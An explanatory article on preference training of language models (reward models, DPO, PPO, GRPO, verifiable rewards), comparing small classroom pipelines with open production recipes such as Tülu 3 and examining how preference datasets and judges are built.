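# How far small classroom preference-training pipelines convey production post-training

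## What is preference training?

Preference training changes how a language model responds by using pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better response in each pair marked. It is part of post-training, which is all the training after pretraining. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. OpenAI set the pattern in 2022 with InstructGPT, whose methods ChatGPT inherited. OpenAI first trained the model on example answers, then built a separate model of human preferences, and then used reinforcement learning to raise the scores that the preference model gave to the first model's responses. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

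Courses teach preference training through what is here called a student pipeline, an exercise on a model of roughly 0.1 to 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), run on one or a few GPUs. Commercial assistants go through far longer procedures, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) notes that the developers of the most complex models have not released full details. The closest thing to production that outsiders can study is an open recipe, a post-training procedure published with its data, code, settings and intermediate models. One is the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3, which Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) applied to models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Student pipelines and open recipes share most of their formulas, so lessons from the small version seem highly transferable.

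### From text predictor to preference pair

In one prompt from Lambert's textbook, a user has to give a presentation tomorrow and is panicking. A pretrained model won't necessarily respond to this as a request for help. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B answered George W. Bush and then continued with governors, executive orders and calendar facts, much like a scraped web page.

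Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the first correction to the pretrained model. Developers collect prompts with good responses, wrap them in a chat template (markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's) and train the model to reproduce the responses. The loss is the same as in pretraining, the negative log-probability of each next token, except that it excludes the prompt's tokens, so the model is trained to answer users' messages but not to write them.

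SFT can supply a response to copy but cannot mark one as a response to avoid. For many prompts, people also find it easier to compare two answers than to write an excellent one. Lambert gives two answers to the presentation prompt. The blunt one tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The warm one acknowledges the stress, then suggests a single practice run and picking one or two points for the audience to remember. Both are fluent and their advice overlaps. If a labeller prefers the warm one, the prompt x, the chosen response y_c and the rejected response y_r form a preference pair. The usual format doesn't record why the labeller chose that response or how strong the preference was.

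The labeller may be a person but is often an LLM judge, a language model that rates or compares responses according to written instructions. A well-known judge prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench contains instructions to give a short explanation and a verdict of A, B or tie, and to avoid favouring the longer answer or the one that comes first. Developers also use LLM judges to evaluate finished models, so a judge's bias towards long answers, for example, can affect both the training labels and the scores meant to check the result.

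### The reward model and the penalty

A reward model turns comparisons into a number. Developers usually take the SFT model, add a small layer that outputs a single score r(x, y) for a prompt and response, and train it on the pairs. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of pairwise contests, links scores to choices. It puts the probability that the labeller prefers y_c at σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the dataset:

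L_RM = −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) )

If the warm and blunt answers have equal scores, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the warm answer leads by 2 points, the loss drops to 0.13, and if it trails by 2 points, the loss rises to 2.13, so pairs in the wrong order dominate the training. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score would leave it unchanged, and a single score has no meaning on its own.

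The next step is to make the language model produce responses that score well, without letting it wander too far. The standard objective is to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here π is the model in training, and the average E runs over prompts from the dataset and responses that π generates. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, normally the SFT model. The KL divergence is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over those responses, which measures how much more probable they are under π than under the reference. The setting β determines how much reward is needed to offset a given increase in log-probability. With β = 0.1, a response whose log-probability has risen by 10 needs one extra point of reward to offset the penalty.

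Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the model being trained can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers. Suppose sympathetic openings won most of the comparisons. The reward model might then keep giving higher scores for more sympathy, and without a penalty the panicking user could get four paragraphs of commiseration and no advice. This is called overoptimization, the point at which raising the score further lowers the quality it was meant to measure.

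A classroom exercise can omit the penalty. In *Homework 2*, a course assignment, students fine-tune the small model GPT-2 to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with no reference model and no β. The reward R is the probability of "positive" from a sentiment classifier. The update adds α · R · ∇log π to the parameters, which is the learning rate times the reward times the direction that makes the sampled text more probable. Because R lies between 0 and 1, every update pushes towards the sampled text, even when it is bad, though the push is stronger when R is higher. The assignment mentions the usual remedy, which is to subtract a baseline from R so that updates make below-average text less probable.

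The larger algorithms differ from this one largely in how they set the baseline and limit each step. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm most associated with early RLHF, gets its baseline from a value model, an additional network about the same size as the model in training. For the presentation prompt, the model generates a new response, the reward model scores it, and the value model predicts the final return at each token. The advantage is the outcome minus the prediction. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. To limit each step, it compares each token's current probability with its probability at the time of sampling. Once the ratio has moved past a set limit in the intended direction (above 1.2 or below 0.8 in Tülu 3), that token stops contributing to the update. In total, PPO uses four networks: the model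 in training, the reference model, the reward model and the value model.

### DPO, with one example worked through

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on preference pairs with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues started from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution. The best possible model gives each response its reference probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

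r(x, y) = β · log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β · log Z(x)

The rescaling term Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which makes it hopelessly expensive to compute. But it depends only on the prompt. The reward-model loss uses the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. Putting the model in training into the remaining expression gives the DPO loss:

L_DPO = −log σ( β · log[ π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x) ] − β · log[ π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x) ] )

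This is the reward-model loss with a different quantity in place of the score. The first logarithm measures how much more or less likely the chosen response has become since training began, the second measures the same for the rejected response, and β scales the difference between them.

Suppose that partway through training, the natural log-probability of the whole warm response has risen by 4 relative to the reference model, and that of the blunt response has fallen by 6. The warm response is now about 55 times as probable as it was, and the blunt one about 1/400 as probable. Over a response of a hundred tokens, these changes average only a few hundredths per token in log-probability. The difference between the two log-ratios is 4 − (−6) = 10. With β = 0.1, the scaled margin is 1.0, σ(1.0) is 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. At the start of training, both log-ratios were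 zero and the loss was 0.69.

A lower β lets the model drift further from its reference. In the same example, β = 0.5 would give a margin of 5 and a loss below 0.01, so this pair would have almost no further effect on the model. With β = 0.01, the margin would be 0.1 and the loss 0.64, close to its starting value, so the pair would keep moving the model away from its reference for much longer. Because β changes the loss even when the model is the same, losses from runs with different β are not comparable.

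The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' changes. If the warm answer had fallen by 2 and the blunt one by 12, the margin would still be 1.0 and the loss still 0.31, even though the answer the labeller preferred would have become less likely. A student who watches only the loss curve cannot tell whether training made the preferred answer more or less likely.

DPO is attractive largely because it takes less compute than PPO. In one comparison during the development of Tülu 3, PPO took about 28 hours on two nodes (multi-GPU machines) and DPO took about 4 hours on one. PPO's average scores were slightly lower, though Lambert and colleagues had not tuned it and thought that more compute or tuning might well raise its scores. For the preference stage, they chose a variant of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the length of the response.

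### GRPO, verifiable rewards and on-policy data

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on DeepSeek's mathematics model, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which keeps PPO's limit on how much the model can change but drops the value model. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. Each response's advantage is its reward minus that average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts at a problem earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the two successes get an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out, the only gradient left comes from the KL term. A tiny classroom model that can't solve any of its training problems therefore learns almost nothing from GRPO.

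Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. In Tülu 3, a correct response earned 10 and an incorrect one 0. For grade-school mathematics, the program extracted the last number in the response and compared it with the known answer. The rest of the objective, including the KL penalty, stayed the same. Developers can use RLVR with or without GRPO, which is an update rule rather than a source of reward. Lambert and colleagues used PPO instead. Prompts without a checkable answer, such as the presentation prompt, still depend on preferences.

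On-policy data are responses sampled from the model being trained, or from its immediate starting checkpoint. Off-policy data come from other models. PPO and GRPO generate on-policy data during training, whereas DPO uses whatever pairs are in the dataset. Rafailov and colleagues described DPO with both responses sampled from the SFT model, but expected people to reuse public datasets in practice. When the SFT model that produced a dataset was unavailable, they first fine-tuned the starting model on the chosen responses to reduce the mismatch between the model and the data.

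Training can also work better when the samples come from the current model. *DeepSeekMath* compared training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on correct answers sampled only from the initial SFT model with training it on correct answers sampled from the current model as it changed. The two methods performed similarly early on, when the current model still resembled the initial one, but sampling from the current model was clearly better later.

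### Three questions about what carries over

Whether a lesson from a small model holds at large scale involves three separate questions: whether the same effect appears, whether the choices rank in the same order, and whether the same numerical settings work. The effect can appear at large scale even when the rankings and settings don't carry over.

Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) observed this split in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*. They ran DPO on five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, over a grid of learning rates (which set the size of each update) and values of β. At every model size, the run with the lowest loss on held-out pairs was not close to the best run on benchmarks, so a student who discovers this at 0.6 billion parameters has learned something that is also true at 14 billion.

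The rankings of training settings, however, differed between small and large models. The authors tried nine combinations of learning rate and β on all five models and ranked them by chat quality. The rankings largely agreed between the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models, and among the three larger ones. But every correlation between a small model and a large one was negative, so combinations that did well on the small models tended to do badly on the large ones. The estimated best learning rate rose between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, then fell with each increase in size up to 14 billion.

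Some of this could be noise, since Mahadik and colleagues trained each combination only once and their two LLM judges ranked the 0.6-billion-parameter runs in conflicting orders. But the judges agreed closely on the 1.7-billion runs, and that model's ranking also conflicted with the larger models' rankings. The largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest Tülu 3.

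## What do students build, and what do they find?

In Stanford's *RL Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, the default project for the spring 2025 course CS224R, students train a model of half a billion parameters with SFT, DPO and an online reinforcement learning method. Other courses set shorter exercises. UNC Charlotte's *ITCS 6101/8101 Homework 6* (2026) and National Taiwan University's *Machine Learning HW7* (2025) both centre on DPO for a narrow task, and *Homework 2* is the film-review exercise on GPT-2. The largest model, at 8 billion parameters, is in Stanford's *CS336 Assignment 5 Supplement (alignment)* (2025), which is entirely optional.

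| Exercise | Model before preference training | Preference data or reward | Test of the result | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, CS224R | Qwen 2.5 0.5B Base, after the student's own SFT | UltraFeedback pairs; a program for arithmetic | Win rate from a 70B reward model; arithmetic score | $100 of credit, over 200 GPU hours |
| UNC Charlotte | Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 1,000 pairs, Spanish over English | 3 questions | University GPU cluster |
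| NTU | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 10 to 50 pairs on one ethical question | 10 prompts | 2 to 3 minutes per run on a T4 GPU |
| *Homework 2* | GPT-2, already fine-tuned on film reviews | Sentiment classifier | 3 language-understanding tasks | Free Colab GPU |
| Stanford, CS336 | Llama 3.1 8B base, after the student's own SFT | Anthropic's HH comparisons | Chat, safety, mathematics and knowledge | 24 H100 hours for SFT, two GPUs for DPO |

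Some newer assignments include more reinforcement learning. In *CSE 5525 (Spring 2026) Default Final Project* (2026), students use Tinker, a hosted training service, to run SFT and then a preference or reward stage on a model of about 1 billion parameters. NYU's *Building LLM Reasoners Assignment 3* (2026) covers SFT and then GRPO with verified rewards on competition mathematics.

### A pipeline for $100

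CS224R students must start from the base version of Qwen 2.5 0.5B, a small open model from Alibaba. Stanford penalises anyone who starts from the Instruct version, which Alibaba has already post-trained. Students run SFT on a filtered part of SmolTalk, a collection of chat responses from GPT-4o, and then DPO on UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 rated responses from other models. For the online stage, they train a reward model on the UltraFeedback pairs and use it with REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO).

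RLOO samples k responses to the same prompt from the current model. The baseline for each response is the average reward of the other k − 1, and the update averages this quantity over the group:

[ R(y_i, x) − (1/(k − 1)) · Σ_{j≠i} R(y_j, x) ] · ∇ log π(y_i | x)

Leaving a response out of its own baseline keeps the two independent, so subtracting the baseline reduces noise without biasing the update. In the earlier example, two of eight attempts succeeded. For each success, the other seven attempts average 1/7, so its advantage is 0.86. For each failure, the others average 2/7, so its advantage is −0.29. A success's advantage is three times as large as a failure's, as it was with GRPO, because the two methods' advantages on any one prompt differ only by a scaling factor. A student who has written RLOO has therefore written most of GRPO's advantage calculation, but not its limit on step size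 or its KL penalty.

The project's second task is Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. A program scores the format and correctness of each answer, so this half of the project is RLVR. Of the five exercises, only this one has on-policy preference pairs. Students sample two responses from their SFT model, use the program to pick the better one, and discard ties. On UltraFeedback, DPO changes the probabilities of text that the student's model did not write and might never write. A falling loss there means the model is better at distinguishing preferred from rejected responses by other models, which may or may not improve its own responses. Students can't measure the value of on-policy data by comparing the two halves, because the tasks also differ.

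To evaluate chat quality, students generate answers from their own model and from Qwen 2.5 0.5B Instruct, and Nvidia's Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B reward model scores both. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the student's model gets the higher score, and Stanford expected 60% or more from both DPO and RLOO. The prompts come from the same dataset as the training pairs, and one reward model decides every comparison, so a 60% win rate doesn't establish that $100 of computing has beaten Alibaba's post-training. It also doesn't test whether the student's model matches the Instruct version at, for example, programming or Chinese.

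### What three project teams found

One team of three students tested whether the order of the preference pairs matters. They ran ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback, training LoRA matrices equal to 0.28% of the model's parameters. They also ran a curriculum version that began with the easiest 20% of pairs and gradually added the rest. A pair counted as easy if the SFT model assigned very different log-probabilities to the pair's two responses. When GPT-4o-mini compared the two models' answers, the curriculum model won 57.0% to 43.0%.

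With 100 test prompts, the standard error of the win rate is √(0.57 × 0.43 / 100), or about 5 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 67%. Two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five. With the same 57 to 43 split, the team would have needed roughly 200 prompts for the interval to exclude 50%. Even that interval would account only for the choice of prompts, because the team compared only one trained model of each kind, and a new random seed could produce a different winner. The team's other comparison, in which DPO beat SFT by 56 to 42 with two ties, is about as uncertain.

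The students also noted that the training loss fell from about 0.70 to 0.35 in 200 steps with the curriculum, while ordinary DPO reached only 0.58 after 800 steps. But the two losses were measured on different pairs. The curriculum run trained first on the pairs with the widest log-probability gaps, and a wide gap often means only that one response is much longer, since every extra token lowers the total log-probability. The students also ran out of time and trained the curriculum model on only 10% of the data, so the order of the pairs may not have been the only difference.

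Curricula were popular. Stanford's *cs224r final projects* lists at least six default projects with "curriculum" or "curricula" in the title. If six teams each tested a useless change on 100 prompts, the chance that at least one would get 57 or more wins is about 46%.

Another student compared SFT, DPO and GRPO on a single L4 GPU, with Nemotron as the judge. Plain SFT won 43.8% of comparisons with the Instruct model, and one answer about buying a house repeatedly included "Confidence: 95%". SFT with a penalty on long answers won 54.9%, DPO 59.3% and GRPO 61.1%. The student credited the length penalty with fixing SFT, but it's hard to see how it could have. The student's formula adds the penalty to the loss. Because the penalty depends on the token count of a sampled response, and the standard gradient calculation can't pass through a token count, it should leave the updates unchanged. The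 student had also made early stopping stricter after the bad runs, which may explain the improvement.

GRPO's small lead of 1.8 points may partly reflect a better fit to Nemotron's scoring. Nemotron scored GRPO's samples during training and then graded the finished models, while DPO learned from UltraFeedback's labels. A second judge would have helped test this.

Jia (2025), in *Role of SFT in RL Tuning of Qwen2.5*, ran DPO with and without SFT beforehand and measured how often the model gave the chosen response a higher log-probability than the rejected one. The base model scored 52.55%, SFT alone 52.20%, SFT followed by DPO 51.05%, and DPO alone 46.85%. Jia concluded from the last two scores that SFT helps DPO, but both DPO runs scored below the base model. All four scores are multiples of 0.05%, which fits a test set of 2,000 pairs. At that size, the drop from 52.55% to 51.05% could be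 chance, but the drop from 52.55% to 46.85% is too large for that.

Part of the problem is Jia's score, which ignores the reference model, whereas DPO trains the change in log-probability relative to that model. Suppose the starting model gives a long chosen response a log-probability 60 lower than that of a short rejected one. DPO could narrow the gap by 10, which is a good margin of 1.0 at β = 0.1, and Jia's score would still count the pair as wrong. Stanford recommends the same shortcut to CS336 students for tracking validation accuracy, so others may well have the same problem.

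The measure could explain a flat score but not a fall below 50%. Jia suspected numerical problems in a rewritten loss, a bug, or the limit of 256 tokens per example, which was needed to fit the GPU's memory. A long prompt can fill all 256 tokens, leaving two identical sequences with no preference to learn. A bug also looks plausible because Jia reported that the DPO loss was about 75% lower throughout training when SFT came first. Both losses would have started at 0.69 if each run had used its own starting model as the reference.

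### SFT, DPO and LoRA on GPT-2

Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, ran a more systematic comparison on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. The model's main task was to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. They turned each of the 283,011 labelled training examples into a preference pair, with the correct label as the chosen response and the wrong label as the rejected one.

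| Training | Best accuracy on 40,430 development examples |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 89.87% |
| DPO only | 89.46% |
| 3 epochs of SFT, then DPO | 89.77% |
| 9 epochs of SFT, then DPO | 90.05% |

The best DPO run beat SFT by 0.18 points, or about 73 extra correct answers. Feng and Yang ran each setting once and didn't claim statistical significance. While choosing settings, they also ran DPO from the same nine-epoch checkpoint with the same learning rate and β, and got 89.75%, slightly below SFT alone. That run may have been shorter, but the two nominally matching DPO runs differ by more than the 0.18-point gain, which supports the authors' caution.

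DPO could add little on this task because it learns from the same labels as SFT and pushes the model in the same direction. When there are only two possible labels, log P(correct) − log P(wrong) equals the gap z between the model's raw scores for them, and the SFT loss is −log σ(z). The DPO loss that Feng and Yang print has no reference model, so it reduces to −log σ(βz). With β = 0.2, this is the SFT loss with the gap multiplied by 0.2. Feng and Yang also attribute the strong result for DPO alone to the similarity of the two signals. That result does not show that a chat model can skip SFT, since a pair of answers to the panicking presenter contains a judgement about tone that no correct-or-incorrect label could supply.

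Their second task was to continue Shakespeare's sonnets from the first three lines, with Shakespeare's continuation as the chosen response and GPT-2's as the rejected one. They measured quality with chrF, which scores the overlap of short character sequences with the original. DPO raised chrF by 0.19 with 97 pairs from the sonnets used for SFT, and by 0.28 with 65 pairs from other sonnets. When they expanded the second set to 325 pairs by adding more rejected continuations for the same 65 prompts, the results got worse, and the best checkpoint was the one from before DPO began. With a single SFT model, chrF had a standard deviation of 0.28 across 20 sampling seeds. Averaging over 20 seeds reduces this noise but doesn't capture the variation between training runs. The development set also had only 12 sonnets.

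Other choices affected accuracy far more than DPO did. Increasing the SFT data from 2,830 to 283,000 examples raised accuracy on the Quora task from 78.7% to 88.7%. After three epochs, full fine-tuning reached 89.24%, while the best of three LoRA settings reached 86.34%. DPO helped the LoRA model somewhat more, raising its best accuracy from 87.70% to 88.48%, but this was still lower than full fine-tuning with SFT alone.

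LoRA did not noticeably speed up training either. Feng and Yang's H100 had memory to spare, so training speed depended on the amount of computation, and LoRA still runs every example through the whole network. On a smaller GPU, a run may not fit in memory. Jia ran out of memory on a T4 with a half-billion-parameter model, a batch size of one and examples of 384 tokens. NTU students train a model 16 times larger on the same type of GPU using Unsloth, a library that reduces memory use. A student who sees no practical benefit from LoRA with GPT-2 on a very large GPU therefore can't assume the same for larger models or smaller GPUs.

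### Starting from a finished assistant

In UNC Charlotte's homework, students run SFT and DPO on different models, so the two steps don't form one pipeline. They run SFT on Qwen3-0.6B-Base with 3,000 reading-comprehension examples, then use DPO to try to teach Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to answer English questions in Spanish. For the DPO pairs, they machine-translate 1,000 English answers and mark each translation as chosen and the original as rejected. NTU students use pairs that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote to push Llama 3 8B Instruct for or against AI-generated art in the style of Studio Ghibli.

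Alibaba and Meta had already post-trained these models to follow instructions and hold a conversation. DPO mostly has to make the model favour something it can already do, such as taking a side in an argument, so NTU students can expect to see a change after a few minutes of training on 50 pairs. The exercise measures one small addition to a much longer process that the student did not run and can't fully inspect, so it doesn't show that preference training needs very little data.

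The starting model also affects what students learn about β and side effects. The reference model in these exercises is a company's finished assistant, so β holds the student's model close to something that is already fluent and polite. If the answers stay coherent after training, that may be largely because of the company's earlier training. The same β applied to a base model would hold it close to a text predictor. A finished assistant also has more abilities that further training can damage. A student who starts from one might see its mathematics get worse after DPO, while a student who uses the same preference pairs on a base model might see only improvement. Training the base version on the same pairs as well, before and after SFT, would help separate the effects of the company's training from those of the student's.

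The base models that CS224R students start from may already have some ability to follow instructions, because developers can include instructions and answers in pretraining data. When Jia compared four models' answers to a question about virtual reality in employee training, the original Qwen2.5-0.5B gave one of the two best, though this is only one example.

NTU's homework has a good control. Students train once with every pair in favour of the art and once with every pair against it, reloading the original model in between. If the two models give opposite opinions, the labels must have caused the difference, whatever Llama's original leaning. Students then ask about Disney-style images and Bach-style music, and repeat the original question in Chinese, to see how far the new opinion extends.

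UNC Charlotte's three evaluation questions can show that something changed, but three is too few to measure how reliable the change is. A model that answers in Spanish only 60% of the time would still answer all three in Spanish about one time in five.

### One dataset, one round, one run

CS224R and CS336 each give students one preference dataset for chat, while open recipes use mixtures with hundreds of thousands of pairs. With a single dataset, a student can't separate the effects of the algorithm from those of the data. If answers get longer after DPO on UltraFeedback, the cause could be DPO itself or a bias toward long answers in GPT-4's ratings, and the student would have to train on a second set of pairs to find out.

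The exercises also stop after one round. The preference pairs reflect the faults of the models that wrote them. By the end of DPO, the student's model has faults of its own, but no one collects new comparisons to correct them. Students may therefore think that developers collect preference data only once.

Online training doesn't entirely solve this, because the reward stays fixed even though the samples are new. In the starter code for *Homework 2*, the sentiment classifier scores the opening of the review together with GPT-2's continuation. A cheerful continuation can still get a low reward if the opening, which GPT-2 can't change, is scathing. Some of the variation in reward is therefore noise, and the basic update has no baseline to reduce it. Students then test the trained model on three tasks from SuperGLUE, a language-understanding benchmark. The assignment doesn't include a test of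 the starting model, and without that score students can't tell whether the training did any damage.

Stanford's CS336 supplement is much better on this point. Students measure factual knowledge, mathematics, chat quality and safety before any training, after SFT and again after DPO. They look for an "alignment tax", meaning a loss of other abilities as the model gets better at what the preference pairs reward. They also read samples of the judge's verdicts and note which ones they disagree with. People provided the preference labels, but Anthropic's models rather than Llama wrote the responses.

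The assignment is expensive for a course, since the judge alone needs two GPUs with more than 80 gigabytes of memory each. Even so, the required DPO experiment is only one epoch on one dataset, and Llama 3.3 70B judges both chat quality and safety. If a student's model scores two points lower in mathematics after DPO, the student would need more runs with different seeds to tell whether DPO consistently causes the drop.

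## Where do production preference pairs come from?

CS224R students download UltraFeedback, which already includes responses and ratings. Making such a dataset is a large part of the work in an open recipe. Commercial developers rarely publish theirs. Lambert and colleagues noted that, as of November 2024, no developer of a top-50 model on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, had released that model's post-training data. Companies' partial descriptions mention both human and synthetic data, but outsiders can't check the proportions. Tülu 3's pairs are synthetic, with responses written by language models and, in most cases, another language model choosing between them.

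### From a prompt to a pair

Tülu 3's procedure updates the one Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used in *UltraFeedback*. They collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. For each prompt, they picked four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from GPT-4 to the much weaker Alpaca-7B, and had each write a response. GPT-4 then rated every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written rationale. The pool included several sizes of the same model family, so that one family's writing style would appear in both good and bad answers.

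Separate ratings seem to make better labels than a single overall score. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on each kind of label and tested both on human comparisons from OpenAI's WebGPT dataset. The model trained on separate ratings matched the human preference 65.2% of the time, and the other model 62.0%. But GPT-4 rated all four responses together when it gave the separate ratings and scored them one at a time when it gave the overall scores, which could explain the difference.

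Lambert and colleagues made most of the Tülu 3 pairs in four steps:

1. They selected prompts. Some came from the SFT data, some from the same sources but not used in SFT, and some from elsewhere, including UltraFeedback. They added constraints, such as a word limit, to some of them.
2. For each prompt, they sampled four models from a newer and larger pool and collected a response from each. For some prompts, one response in the pair came from Tülu 3's own SFT model.
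3. GPT-4o rated each response from 1 to 5 on the same four aspects.
4. They averaged each response's four ratings. The response with the highest average became the chosen one, and a random response with a lower average became the rejected one.

Suppose four answers to the panicking presenter have average scores of 4.75, 4.25, 4 and 2.5. The first is the chosen response, and the rejected one is picked at random from the other three, so the gap between their scores could be as small as 0.5 or as large as 2.25. Averaging can also easily give the same score to a warm answer with poor advice and a curt answer with good advice.

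Lambert and colleagues built one group of pairs without a judge. They took prompts with several constraints, had GPT-4o relax one constraint, and used the response to the relaxed prompt as the rejected response to the original. For example, if a prompt asks for three tips in under 50 words, GPT-4o might drop the word limit, and an otherwise good 80-word answer then becomes the rejected response.

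The final mixtures combined several kinds of pair. WildChat is a public collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT.

| Prompts | Pairs in the 8B mixture | Pairs in the 70B mixture |
|---|---|---|
| From SFT, both responses from other models | 96,911 | 96,911 |
| From SFT, one response from the Tülu 3 SFT model | 19,444 | 19,444 |
| Older SFT prompts with added constraints | 65,530 | 65,530 |
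| WildChat, prompts that contain constraints | 10,792 | 10,792 |
| WildChat, also used in SFT | 17,207 | 17,207 |
| WildChat, not used in SFT | none | 82,783 |
| UltraFeedback, cleaned | 41,635 | 41,635 |
| Synthetic prompts with one constraint relaxed | 19,890 | none |
| Total | 271,409 | 334,302 |

UltraFeedback supplied only 15% of the 8B mixture and 12% of the 70B one. In the best-scoring trial mixture, Lambert and colleagues kept only UltraFeedback's prompts and generated new responses and ratings.

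The developers settled on these mixtures by trial and error, mostly at 8 billion parameters, and their choices would be hard to guess from the topics of the prompts. Adding the pairs with a relaxed constraint to the best trial mixture lowered the benchmark average from 62.27 to 61.99, but the developers kept them at 8B because they wanted better instruction-following. Similar synthetic sets for mathematics and programming didn't improve scores in those subjects, so they left those sets out. They also used a program to check the chosen responses to prompts with added constraints, and only about 26,000 of 66,000 met the constraints. Training on the verified pairs raised the instruction-following score by just one point, and the final mixtures contain unverified pairs.

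### More prompts, or more pairs per prompt?

Lambert and colleagues tested two ways of enlarging a preference dataset. When they added pairs with new prompts, several benchmark scores rose noticeably. When they made more pairs from UltraFeedback's existing responses, increasing the dataset from 64,000 to 180,000 and then 383,000 pairs, the average score hardly changed, and scores on grade-school mathematics, reading comprehension and chat fell slightly.

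This is probably because the extra pairs add no new text or judgements. Four responses to a prompt can form six pairs, so 63,967 prompts give 383,802 pairs, and the largest dataset held practically all of them. GPT-4's ratings of the four responses already determine all six preferences.

Adding new prompts also helps only up to a point. During the development of Olmo 3, the Allen Institute's 2025 family of open models, scores on a chat benchmark and a logic benchmark peaked at roughly 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on competition mathematics were still rising. The developers ended up tuning the size of the dataset, much like the learning rate.

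Whether a prompt has already appeared in SFT matters less. Lambert and colleagues got slightly better results from 100,000 prompts not used in SFT than from 100,000 reused ones. With WildChat, however, the reused prompts alone did better than reused and unused ones together. The 70B mixture still includes 82,783 unused WildChat prompts.

Lambert and colleagues also compared on-policy and off-policy data. Using the same SFT prompts for all three, they built one dataset with responses only from other models, a second in which one response in every pair came from the 8B SFT model, and a blend of the two. Including on-policy responses gave a better average than leaving them out, though even in the second dataset, the other response in each pair was off-policy.

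The best Tülu 3 mixture beat plain UltraFeedback by 1.8 points at 8B and by 3.3 points at 70B. Lambert and colleagues suggest the gap is wider at 70B because most of UltraFeedback's responses came from models weaker than the 70B model they were training. Their explanation is plausible, but their mixture also had several times as many pairs, newer responses and a different selection of prompts, so the comparison can't show which of these differences mattered.

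### Does it matter who does the labelling?

Lambert and colleagues compared five judges by having each label the same responses to 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, then training a model on each set of labels.

| Judge | Average score of the trained model |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.6 |

Much of the 0.7-point spread could be noise between training runs. Lambert and colleagues chose GPT-4o mainly because it was convenient and cheap. The largest difference was on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval, where the model trained on Llama 70B's labels scored 18.6 and the one trained on Llama 405B's labels scored 21.5. All five judges were capable models, though, so we can infer little from this result about labels from a model with one billion parameters. The five might also disagree when grading finished models.

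### Learning from the difference

If capable judges are nearly interchangeable, a good preference pair may not need a judge, or even a good answer. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses (the delta), even when neither is better than what the model already writes.

In one experiment, researchers removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model ranked near or above Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, then trained the stronger Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the rest. SFT on the chosen responses lowered the 8B model's average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, as expected from imitating worse answers. DPO on the same pairs raised it from 63.9 to 64.5.

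A toy experiment makes the mechanism easier to see. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct normally wrote 5.9 bold headings per response. Geng and colleagues trained it on responses with two or three:

| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on three headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, three preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two preferred to three | 1.1 |
| DPO, three preferred to three | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model towards the number of headings in the examples. DPO pushed it to add headings far beyond any number in the data, until nearly every word was a heading. This happened because nothing in the pairs indicated that three were enough. The same would apply to any other consistent difference between chosen and rejected responses, wanted or not.

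They then tried to replace Tülu 3's preference pairs without using a judge. For the same prompts, they took every chosen response from Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct and every rejected one from the 1.5B version. The Tülu 3 8B SFT model averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks and Qwen 3B averaged 57.5, so the chosen responses came from a model about as strong overall as the one being trained. After DPO on these pairs, the Tülu model scored 63.4, compared with 63.0 after DPO on the original pairs. The new recipe avoided about $10,000 in GPT-4o fees, and generating its responses took about 6% of the original computation. GPT-4o agreed with the size-based labels on 80.5% of pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave a score of 62.9.

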